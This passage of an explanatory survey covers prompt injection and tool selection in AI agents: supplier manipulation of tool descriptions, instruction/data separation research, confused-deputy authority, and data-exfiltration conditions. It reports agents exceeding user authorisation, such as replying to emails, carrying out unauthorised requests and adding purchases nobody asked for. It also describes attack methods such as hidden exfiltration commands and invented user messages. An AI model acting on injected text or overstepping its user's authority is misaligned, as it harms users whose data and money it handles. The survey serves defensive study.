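Wang and colleagues rewrote descriptions to make them more useful, but a supplier could also rewrite them just to get chosen. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a supplier could gain this way. The study used ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses, with five real services for each task and 100 requests. An automated method rewrote the name and description of one service at a time and left its function unchanged. For comparison, the study also tested adding a few fixed promotional sentences to the description.

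Each service was promoted in turn, so the average starting share, measured this time, was close to 20%. The table shows the promoted service's average share of choices.

| Model | Original description | Automated rewriting | Fixed promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
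| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |

On five of the six models, the fixed sentences worked better than the automated method, even though the automated figures count only the best of several attempts. So a supplier doesn't need technical skill to gain an advantage. The effect also varies greatly between models. According to Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference*, a server generally has no information about which model is using its descriptions, so even an honest supplier may write something that suits one model and not another.

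Sneh and colleagues adapted the fixed text from an earlier experiment in which models chose between two tools with the same function. One tool had a plain description, while the other had an added assertive claim that it was the best choice. Models picked the tool with the assertive description about seven times as often.

The experimenters ran each pair in both orders because models also tend to favour the first tool in a list. A model that always took the first tool would choose each version half the time, so order cannot explain a ratio of 7 to 1. If the same preference held against four plain competitors, the assertive tool would get 7 of every 11 choices, or 64%, which is near the middle of the range for the fixed text in the table.

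This comparison was missing when ChatGPT chose Expedia's plugin over its rivals in 2023. Forceful wording could have led to that choice even if Expedia had not been famous, but the experiment used newer models than ChatGPT had then and does not prove that wording was the cause.

### Bias without an attacker

Models also have strong preferences among ordinary descriptions that nobody has tampered with. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten tasks, each with five interchangeable services and 100 requests. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each service came first once. This let them separate a preference for a particular service from a preference for a position in the list. They scored both in the same way:

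bias = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of services, and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to service i, or to position i in the list. The score is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same one of five.

Average bias scores for particular services ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores for position bias ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which means half of DeepSeek's choices would have had to move to other positions to remove the bias. When one service stood out, the models tended to choose it wherever it was in the list. The order mattered more when no service stood out. A travel company with an ordinary flight search might therefore get more bookings just because the user connected it first.

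The best predictor of whether a service was chosen was how closely its description matched the user's request, but a statistical model using seven features, including this one, explained less than 40% of the variation in choices. Scrambling descriptions generally changed the choices more than scrambling names did. Extra training on text full of one service's details also raised that service's share of a small Qwen3 model's choices from 0.6% to 12.8%. In the same way, a well-known company could have an advantage before it writes its description.

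Blankenstein and colleagues compared the existing descriptions of 50 services and found that promotional wording had little consistent influence. This suggests only that ordinary advertising language in a catalogue doesn't explain much, because the promotional language may be mild and other differences can hide its effect. The result therefore may not contradict Sneh and colleagues, who added strong promotional text to a description and measured the change. Their experiment is better evidence of what a determined supplier could achieve.

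A platform can remove the advantage of coming first by shuffling the list. Blankenstein and colleagues also tried having a smaller model pick out all the services able to do the job, then choosing one of them at random, which spread selections much more evenly. Random choice is fair to suppliers, but a user might prefer the cheapest or most reliable service.

All of these models are now old. Even *BiasBusters*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, includes no model newer than 2025. The larger Qwen models were less biased than the smaller ones, which is some reason to expect improvement, but the exact ratios should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026. The tests also used services that could all do the job, so when a model favoured one, its rivals lost business but the user still got the requested result, such as a weather forecast. Users lose out if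 the favoured service is worse, more expensive or dishonest, and neither experiment measured how often that happens in practice.

### Two tools with the same name

Even when the model picks the right tool, the application can run a different one. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) tested Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, four applications that connect models to MCP servers. They set up two servers that each offered a tool called "send_email" and compared the tool the model chose, as recorded in OpenAI's logs, with the tool the application ran.

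Cursor, a program for writing code, got this wrong. It added each server's name to that server's tools before showing them to the model. In the logged example, the model chose the tool from the second server, but Cursor ignored the server name and ran the tool from the first. It always ran the tool that came first in its list, whichever one the model chose. A better description or a more careful model would not have helped, because the error was in Cursor's code.

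Li and Gao ran each combination of application and model five times, which is enough to show that the fault existed but not how many users it affected. They reported it in only one of the four applications, Cursor, but found a related weakness in all four. If a user removed a server and then returned to an old conversation, the model could find one of the server's tools in the history and call it. The application would then try to run the tool without checking that it still existed. The call failed, and the model sometimes chose a wrong tool in response.

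Name collisions are more likely to matter when a tool's description instructs the model to call another tool by name. Li and Gao found five servers whose developers had written such instructions. On one email server, the description included an instruction to call "mark_email_as_handled" after finishing a task, to clear the message from the inbox. This is harmless unless another connected server has a tool with the same name, in which case an application with Cursor's fault could run the wrong one.

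People choosing a server can also be confused by similar names. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In about 81% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these similarities may be innocent, since developers have no common naming rule, but a user could easily install the wrong package.

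Li and Gao reported the "send_email" fault to Cursor, which acknowledged it and classed it as a functional issue. That describes the cause fairly, since the code matched names incorrectly. But if the first server on a user's list was untrustworthy, it could have received an email that the model had tried to send through another company.

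## Can a model tell instructions from data?

Cursor's fault was in ordinary code, which a programmer can fix, but there may be no line of code to fix when a model mistakes a sentence in an email for the user's request. SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, does have a complete remedy.

### A database query and a prompt

Suppose the travel company's website lets customers look up a booking by surname. A programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever the customer types between single quotation marks. A customer named O'Brien gets an error, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and reads "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can use the same flaw to add their own command.

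The remedy is a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for the name:

SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?

The database reads this text and makes a plan to go through the bookings and compare each surname with a value. The value arrives separately, and the plan only lets the database compare it. If a customer types an entire database command into the box, the database looks for a passenger whose surname is that command and finds nobody.

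A prompt has no built-in separation between instructions and data. An email in the prompt enters the same calculation that produces the next tool call, and role markers affect that calculation only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markers as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

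The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned developers not to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training models to resist them and marking the data all try to add the distinction afterwards. He concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate the risk, and should make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage when they do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

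Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010 because databases had become a core part of many websites before most developers dealt with the problem. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

His premise is right about how conventional models are built, but it doesn't settle how they behave. These models learned to distinguish nouns from verbs well, though nobody built that distinction into them. They might also learn to distinguish a user's request from a quoted email, and experiments are needed to measure how reliably they do so.

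### What a model takes for the user's voice

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this distinction inside four openly available models. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five kinds of role marker, including those for the user and for tool results. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the numbers the model computes for each token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from differences the markers caused.

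The researchers then took text that real users had written to chatbots and placed it between the markers for a tool result. If the markers had determined how the models represented the text, the classifier should have labelled nearly all of it as tool text. Instead, it gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from the user, depending on the model, and at most 20% of coming from a tool. The models seem to represent text marked as the user's and text that sounds like a user's in much the same way.

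This confusion also predicted whether an agent would obey a hidden command. Ye and colleagues hid a command to send out a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied how the pages presented it. They grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the command registered as the user's text. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

The different presentations could have influenced the agent in other ways, although the relationship also held among similar presentations. The four models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, the finding helps explain why it isn't enough for a platform to stop outsiders from inserting genuine markers, since they can still write like a user.

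### Defining and measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition of the property that parameterised queries have and prompts lack. They treat a model g as having two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They add a short extra instruction x, called a probe, to one input or the other and compare the results:

separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

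D measures how much the model's likely answers differ when a probe is placed in the instructions rather than in the data. A model that simply joins the two inputs together would score zero, because its answers would be the same wherever the probe was, while one that never follows instructions in the data would score high.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has too many possible answers. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that was unlikely to appear otherwise. In one item, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. The practical score counts only the items where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of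 those items where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data.

Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 such items. The nine models they tested scored from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Google's Gemma-2B. More capable models often did worse, with GPT-4 at 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. The researchers suspect that capable models do both jobs because they can handle both at once.

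These first scores are somewhat unfair, because the test put the data in the user's turn and models are trained to follow instructions there. With a prompt that identified which block contained the data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%. GPT-4 also helped to write the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, it obeyed about 400 probes it should have ignored. Extra training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But when the probes were in the instructions and should have been answered, the share these models answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

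All of these models are now old, but researchers still use the dataset. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a current version that tests each item with six fixed attacks, which differ in form and in where they appear in the data. Published SEP figures aren't always comparable, because some are separation scores and others are attack success rates.

The probes are also harmless, so a poor separation score doesn't directly measure danger. A model that tells the user about crows might still refuse to send their money to a stranger. But the same weakness can lead to an unwanted action. Zverev and colleagues told an email assistant built on a Phi-3 model to summarise messages and never to act on requests in them. When a message from a colleague asked the recipient to confirm that it had arrived, the model sent the confirmation.

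### Building the boundary into the model

A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a conventional model, the word "book" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in Ana's email, and the model has to work out from the surrounding tokens which one it is reading. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this step. The software that runs the model labels each piece of text as instruction or data, and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

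(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation keeps all the information in the embedding but makes its origin recognisable. The sender of an email can't prevent the rotation, because it depends on the label and not on the wording. The model needs some further training to process the rotated tokens.

Across the models tested, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of conventional models with the same training. For single-turn attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. However, on one combination of model and test, the rate rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. None of the training examples contained attacks, so the improvement came from the new design.

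To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the inserted instructions ordinary embeddings and left everything else unchanged. The model then followed them almost twice as often. In one of the ASIDE models, a simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer. That model's remaining failures therefore occurred even though information about where the text came from was available inside it.

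Newer designs do better on prewritten tests. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) adds a term for each token's origin to attention, the step in which a model weighs tokens against one another. On SEP, attacks succeeded 0.5% to 0.7% of the time. Switching the term off after training raised the rate to 29.5% in one model and 72.0% in another. These models therefore rely heavily on the term, but the comparison exaggerates its benefit over a conventional model, which never learned to depend on it.

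An attacker who can adapt the text to the model is much harder to stop. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which also marks data by means other than tokens, tested its design with an automated search that had access to the model's internal numbers. For each of 50 items, the search had 500 steps to find a short passage that worked. It succeeded on 36, although the typical success took 69 steps with the marking and only one without. The researchers then trained the model against a similar attacker, an approach that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had proposed. After this training, the attacker got the model to follow an instruction on only one or two of the 50 items, even by a strict count.

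This was a demanding test because the attacker could see the model's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant normally can't. The improvement is large, but it came from training on attacks, which a parameterised query doesn't need, and a different kind of search might find more effective attacks.

ASIDE also leaves the labelling to the software around the model, and its tests cover only single exchanges. This approach to labelling suits an email program in which every message is data. An assistant that reads tool descriptions, error messages and saved memories needs finer labels, because a tool description should have some influence on how the assistant uses the tool but none on what it does with the user's money.

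### What can be proved

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to prove that a conventional model can't guarantee that it will separate instructions from data. Their argument starts from the overlap in vocabulary. For three common tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens), 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in ordinary users' messages, and each shared token has the same embedding in both.

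They then consider any method that guesses from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible method makes errors at the rate

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best method for telling them apart would be wrong 1% of the time. The researchers assume that some overlap remains in the later layers too, and measurements on one Llama model fit that assumption.

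A model can use untrusted text only if the text influences its output. An attacker can phrase the same content in endlessly many ways, but training covers only a finite number. Pant and colleagues therefore conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that irrelevant changes in wording will never alter a decision, such as whether to call a tool.

This is a good reason not to promise perfection based on training alone. But the proof's last step goes further, from "training on these examples does not guarantee the right behaviour" to "the model gets some case wrong". That doesn't follow, since a model trained on finitely many sums could still add every pair of numbers correctly. The theorem also gives no failure rate. In the researchers' small test, two models refused all five attacks.

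The result does not cover designs that enforce separation by construction, such as separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, or external software that decides whether a tool may run. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example. This seems generous, because ASIDE marks tokens only at the network's input, and later layers can mix them. ASIDE models also still followed some injected instructions, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still offer no guarantee.

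### When data should change the action

Even if all data were perfectly labeled, an assistant would sometimes need to act on suggestions in it. When a user says "book the flight Ana suggested in her email", the email is data, but it has to determine which flight the assistant books. An assistant that ignored every suggestion in its data would be safe from instructions injected into the email, but it could not complete the task.

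*ARGUS* (2026) calls such a task context-dependent and writes the correct next action as

aₜ = π(q, Cₜ)

Here q is the user's request and Cₜ is everything relevant that the agent has read before step t. When a program queries a database for a surname, the programmer has decided in advance what to do with any name. The agent, however, has to use Ana's email to help choose its action, and the limits on the email's influence come from the user's request, which may not spell them out.

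Abdelnabi, who worked on the 2024 definition of separation, has since argued that separation is the wrong goal for many agents. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that invited a reply from the recipient's assistant. They gave each email to a model with a user request that either asked only for a summary or asked the assistant to send confirmations. The assistant should have replied only in the second case.

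Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, replied to emails more than 97% of the time when the user asked for replies. When the user asked for a summary, it still replied about half the time. A version with extra training against prompt injection did worse, at 85% to 88%. The emails were the same under both requests, so a filter that checks only the email can't determine whether a reply would be right.

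In another test, a colleague's email contained two requests, and the user had authorised only one. Ana's email might similarly suggest a flight and also ask for the user's passport number. Both come from Ana and would carry the same label, but the user has asked the assistant to act only on the flight suggestion.

Across 100 such cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also carried out the unauthorised request in 65%, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside communication needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Clear limits from the user also helped in the tests of overeager agents, which involved no attacker.

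Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof that some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose Ana's email says the user has already agreed to a more expensive fare. This could be true, or someone could have made it up. If the assistant can't check, it sees the same text in both cases and must carry out the request with the same probability p. It then wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p and wrongly carries out the dishonest one with probability p. These error rates add up to 1, however intelligent the model is.

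The assistant can avoid this problem by asking the user or checking a record of the agreement. The proof doesn't establish how often an agent will face a claim it can't check, and it doesn't justify the "always" in the paper's title. Its practical lesson is that an agent missing a fact it needs can't make up for it by interpreting the text better.

### Is it more like fraud?

OpenAI defines prompt injection as a form of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving something away. According to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be plain commands on a web page, but the most effective ones now resemble a plausible business email. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, which worked in 50% of tests with a particular user request. Recognising such a message is much like recognising a lie, and a filter often lacks the facts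 to do so.

OpenAI compares an agent to an employee who gives refunds to customers. Some customers will lie, and the company doesn't expect the employee to catch them all, so its software also limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a human would have in its position. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though such a model may be too expensive for some uses.

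OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder called the comparison misleading. There is a good case for that objection, because the comparison makes a flaw in the software sound like an ordinary risk of dealing with strangers. An employee who reads a customer's letter may believe a lie in it, but will rarely think that their manager wrote it. Ye and colleagues found something close to this confusion about who wrote a text in the models they examined.

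The comparison fits other attacks well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 email false claims of authority to an assistant running on the same model, and revise the emails after each failure. With up to 45 emails per scenario, the attacker got an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of scenarios. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user. The assistant treated the invented message as the user's own words, so it was wrong about both the source and the facts. A reliable label for the email's origin should help with the first error, but it would not help if Ana herself lied about the fare.

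Both OpenAI and the NCSC therefore recommend limiting what a model can do when an attack succeeds. They differ more over how far models might improve, which the lack of a guaranteed boundary leaves open. If one hostile email in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success. If one in 100,000 succeeds, the chance is about 1%. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on whether the assistant can only draft replies or can also empty a bank account.

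Other security methods also accept a small chance of failure. An attacker could guess an encryption key, but cryptographers can calculate how unlikely a random guess is to succeed. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, because its measured failure rate applies only to the kinds of attack already tried, and a new kind may succeed much more often.

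## When does a misreading become a misuse of authority?

A misreading becomes a misuse of authority when the assistant uses a permission the attacker lacks to act on it, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. Programs had this problem long before language models existed, and the best-known case involved a compiler.

### The compiler and the billing file

Around 1977, a customer of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, destroyed the company's billing records by typing a file name. Norm Hardy, who worked there, told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

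Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX and had it keep the statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

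The code had been correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could have refused names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused anything in SYSX, but the directory didn't exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have had legitimate access to it. Banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

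Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It was supposed to write debugging output with the user's authority and statistics with its own, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority, because it applies automatically to whatever the program does. UT Austin's lecture *Confused Deputy* attributes the accident to too much ambient authority.

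Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. If the compiler asked to open the billing file on the user's authority, the request would now fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix did not extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

### A name that carries its own permission

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file, instead of typing a name for the compiler to open with its own authority. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

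In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and argue that access control lists, the more common system, can't provide it. An access control list records who may use each resource, so programs have to refer to the resource by a separate name. Anyone can type the name of a file they have no right to open, and a more privileged program may open it for them.

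Hardy had a stake in this conclusion, since by 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built a capability-based operating system. But his argument about the compiler doesn't depend on that product.

### The flight assistant as a deputy

The assistant that books Ana's flight has much in common with the compiler.

| | Tymshare's compiler | The flight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model, with the platform that carries out its calls |
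| Source of authority | The user who ran it, and Tymshare's permission to write in SYSX | The user who connected the accounts, and the company that offers the assistant |
| Who supplies the words | The user who typed a file name | The user, and anyone whose text is in a tool description or result |
| Where outside words enter | The field for the output file | The mailbox search, the calendar check, the flight search, and any error or confirmation |
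| What the final check covers | Whether the compiler may write to the file | Whether the user's account may send the email or make the payment |
| Possible harm | Lost billing records | A message, booking or payment the user didn't want |

Suppose the mailbox search also returns a stranger's email, and text in it leads the model to send out the user's passport details. To do so, the model calls the email tool, and the platform attaches the user's login. The email company receives a properly formed request from the account's owner and has no reason to refuse it.

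Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a similar case involving two agents. A user asks one agent to summarise invoices, and it reads a message that requests a payment. It passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service recognises the second agent's login and can't detect that a stranger's message started the chain.

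Surapani and colleagues list three differences from Hardy's case: a model's choices are probabilistic and depend on its input, several parties share the authority, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command. The last difference strains the analogy most. Hardy's compiler correctly treated the file name as a request from its user, and its only error was using the wrong authority to carry it out. A model may not correctly identify whether the attacker's sentence is a request to it at all.

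*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) argues that in the traditional case it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, while with an agent it is unclear what that party intended. The flight assistant can be confused in both ways.

### Three uses of one term

Researchers use the term "confused deputy" differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it whenever injected text manipulates an agent into misusing legitimate authority, which is also the sense used here. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve it for cases where a user gets an agent to do something the user has no permission to do. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent fetches them with its own access to the personnel database.

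According to Siu and colleagues, indirect prompt injection requires both an instruction from an unauthorised source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task. If a user asks a cooking assistant to follow an online recipe, the recipe's oven temperature is a legitimate instruction even though it comes from outside.

An example from Siu and colleagues shows how hard this line is to draw. Text on a recipe site tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to use for the ingredients. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet they also say that the payment serves the shopping task, and their formula allows instructions from outsiders whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow the payment. To exclude it, the definition would have to specify which choices within the task the user has left to outsiders, such as letting Ana choose the flight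 but not the card.

The narrower kind of confused deputy is easier to fix. The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant whose tool returned the records of any patient whose number the model supplied. A logged-in patient could get someone else's records by asking for them. Adding a rule to the system message stopped that request, but text hidden in a web page could still extract the records. The attack failed once the tool itself checked the patient number against the login.

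Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". That is right for the medical assistant, because the patient never had permission to see the other records. But the flight assistant's user has permission to read their own mail and send messages from their own account. An authorization check would approve the stranger's request because it comes through that user's login.

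The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a different problem. Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many applications to another company's service, such as a calendar. The proxy uses one fixed identity for all the applications, so the calendar company can't tell them apart. Once a user approves the connection, the calendar company stores that consent in the user's browser. An attacker can then register an application with the proxy and get the user to click a link. The calendar company finds the stored consent and skips the approval screen, and the attacker's application gets access to the user's calendar.

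This is close to Hardy's case, because a program uses authority it received for one party to act for another. The attack doesn't require a model to read anything, and the remedy is ordinary code that makes the proxy ask for the user's consent separately for each application. Fixing this confused deputy problem therefore doesn't protect against hostile emails. According to the guidance, version 2026-07-28 of the protocol deprecates the form of registration this attack uses, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable.

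### What capabilities would prevent

A platform could apply Hardy's remedy by giving the assistant capabilities for one task instead of access to the user's whole account. For Ana's flight, these might allow it to search messages from Ana, read one week of the calendar and pay one airline. A stranger's text couldn't make the assistant delete old emails or pay someone else, because the assistant would have no capability for either.

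Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy "cannot arise" if a program has only the authority that comes with its references. This is true of authority unrelated to the task. However, Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gives a formal treatment in which capabilities fail to prevent some of these attacks. The paper is about ordinary programs, not language models.

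A participant in *Confused deputy*, an online discussion among capability researchers, describes the condition behind the stronger claim: a deputy is safe if it identifies things only by capabilities. Many ordinary programs don't meet this condition, and language models are especially poorly suited to it because they read names, dates and addresses in text and write them into their tool calls.

The scope of each capability also matters. Surapani and colleagues point out that a single capability for an entire email service still grants too much. If the assistant may send email to anyone, it can send Ana's itinerary to the wrong address without exceeding its permissions. The same problem arises with payments in a banking example from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), where text in a transaction record gets the assistant to pay an attacker. The user has authorised payments, so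 only the recipient is wrong.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore added a check on where sensitive values come from. Their system refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, but allows it if the user also supplied the name. They tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with injected text, running each of 949 attacks once. The attack success rate fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. These attacks weren't designed with knowledge of the defence. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used values that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or fields it had not marked as untrusted.

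The flight request is hard for such a check to handle. The user asked for "the flight Ana suggested", so the flight number appears only in her email. If the policy treats flight numbers as sensitive and her email as untrusted, it will block the booking the user asked for. If it doesn't protect flight numbers, text in another email could change which flight the assistant books.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose a monitor checks who is acting, for what purpose, and the data's labels and destination, but not the content itself. It must then give the same answer for a harmless message and one containing a secret if everything else matches. If the assistant may write to a calendar shared with colleagues, this monitor can't stop it from putting a passport number in the title of an entry.

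Their experiment had the same weakness. They built 26 attacks around what the monitor could and couldn't see, and three leaked secret data. All three did so through comments on a public code review, which the task allowed. A different defence, which blocked any message containing the secret, stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

The monitor's protection also depends on whoever grants the permissions. In another of their tests, the researchers granted the narrowest permissions, and the monitor stopped all 45 attacks. When they also allowed one outside web address for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before.

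### Why the NCSC calls models "inherently confusable"

A redesign could remove the flaw in Hardy's compiler. David C of the NCSC sees no such remedy for a model, so he calls it "inherently confusable". Prompts also have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

He recommends that developers assume an attacker has direct access to the model's tools and ask what would happen. This gives a sensible upper limit on the harm, though it overstates some attacks. For example, an attacker who can only send the assistant an email can't read the mailbox directly, and learns nothing unless the assistant sends information back.

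He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A user wouldn't let a random sender use their payment account, so a model reading that sender's email shouldn't be able to use it either.

Applied strictly, this rule would also stop the assistant from booking the flight. Ana has no authority over the user's money, and after reading her email, the assistant would have none either until the user approved the booking. The rule is very safe because it doesn't require the model to recognise an attack, but it rules out many of the tasks that people most want to hand over completely.

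### Three conditions for data theft

Permissions that are reasonable on their own can be dangerous in combination. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, which together can leak the file.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, turned this into a simple rule for users. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of the following:

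- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The flight assistant meets all three conditions through its email tool alone, before the user has connected any other service. The user's mailbox contains a passport scan, a stranger can send an email to that mailbox, and the assistant can send email.

If the assistant uses a separate mailbox containing only travel offers and has no access to other private information, the stranger's email may still mislead it. The assistant might even reply to the stranger, but the reply would not include the passport number, because the assistant never had it.

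The user could instead keep the passport scan in the mailbox but remove the untrusted content. They would have to read Ana's email themselves, type in the flight and keep all other text from outsiders away from the model. The assistant could still make a mistake, but no stranger could direct it. This is hard to do for travel, because outsiders also write fare conditions and calendar invitations.

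The remaining option is to let the assistant read the mailbox and write a private summary, but not send messages or contact outside services. The stranger's text might distort the summary, but it couldn't get the passport number to the stranger.

This last condition covers more than email. Willison notes that a tool can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. Even a flight search sends information to the travel company. If that company is the attacker, the assistant can leak the passport number by putting it in a search field. An assistant that couldn't send data to anyone couldn't search for flights, so in practice the platform has to limit which companies receive data and what the assistant can send them.

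According to Willison, companies promptly fixed almost all the data-theft flaws that researchers reported in their products, usually by closing the route the data took. Ordinary code can close such a route, even if the model gets no better at recognising an attack. But he warns that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. One supplier's tool may provide access to private data and another's a way to send it out, and neither supplier can see the whole combination.

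The platform can detect when an agent holds a risky combination of permissions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system can forbid an agent from holding two kinds of permission at once. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, their software checked all 28 possible pairs and found no allowed pair that combined sensitive data with outside communication. The check depends on the developer's labels. If the developer hasn't marked a flight-search tool as outside communication, the software won't count it as a way for data to leave.

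### Harms without stolen data

Willison's rule concerns data theft, and an assistant can do other damage without meeting all three conditions. A ticket seller could put text in its fare notes that gets the assistant to buy a more expensive ticket. No private data would need to leak, and the only authority misused would be the user's permission to pay. An attacker could also get the assistant to delete messages, cancel a meeting or send Ana an insulting reply. Even an assistant that can't act can give the user false information about which flight is cheapest.

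An overeager assistant can also make unwanted purchases even when there is no attacker. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a recipe and its ingredients, and the assistant also adds a frying pan to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand.

Willison also quotes a broader rule from a paper on designing safer agents. Once an agent has read untrusted text, developers should make it impossible for that text "to trigger any consequential actions". The rule would cover purchases and deletions as well as theft. In the case of Ana's email, the assistant could find her flight and fill in the booking form, but the user would have to approve the payment.

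## What has gone wrong in real products?

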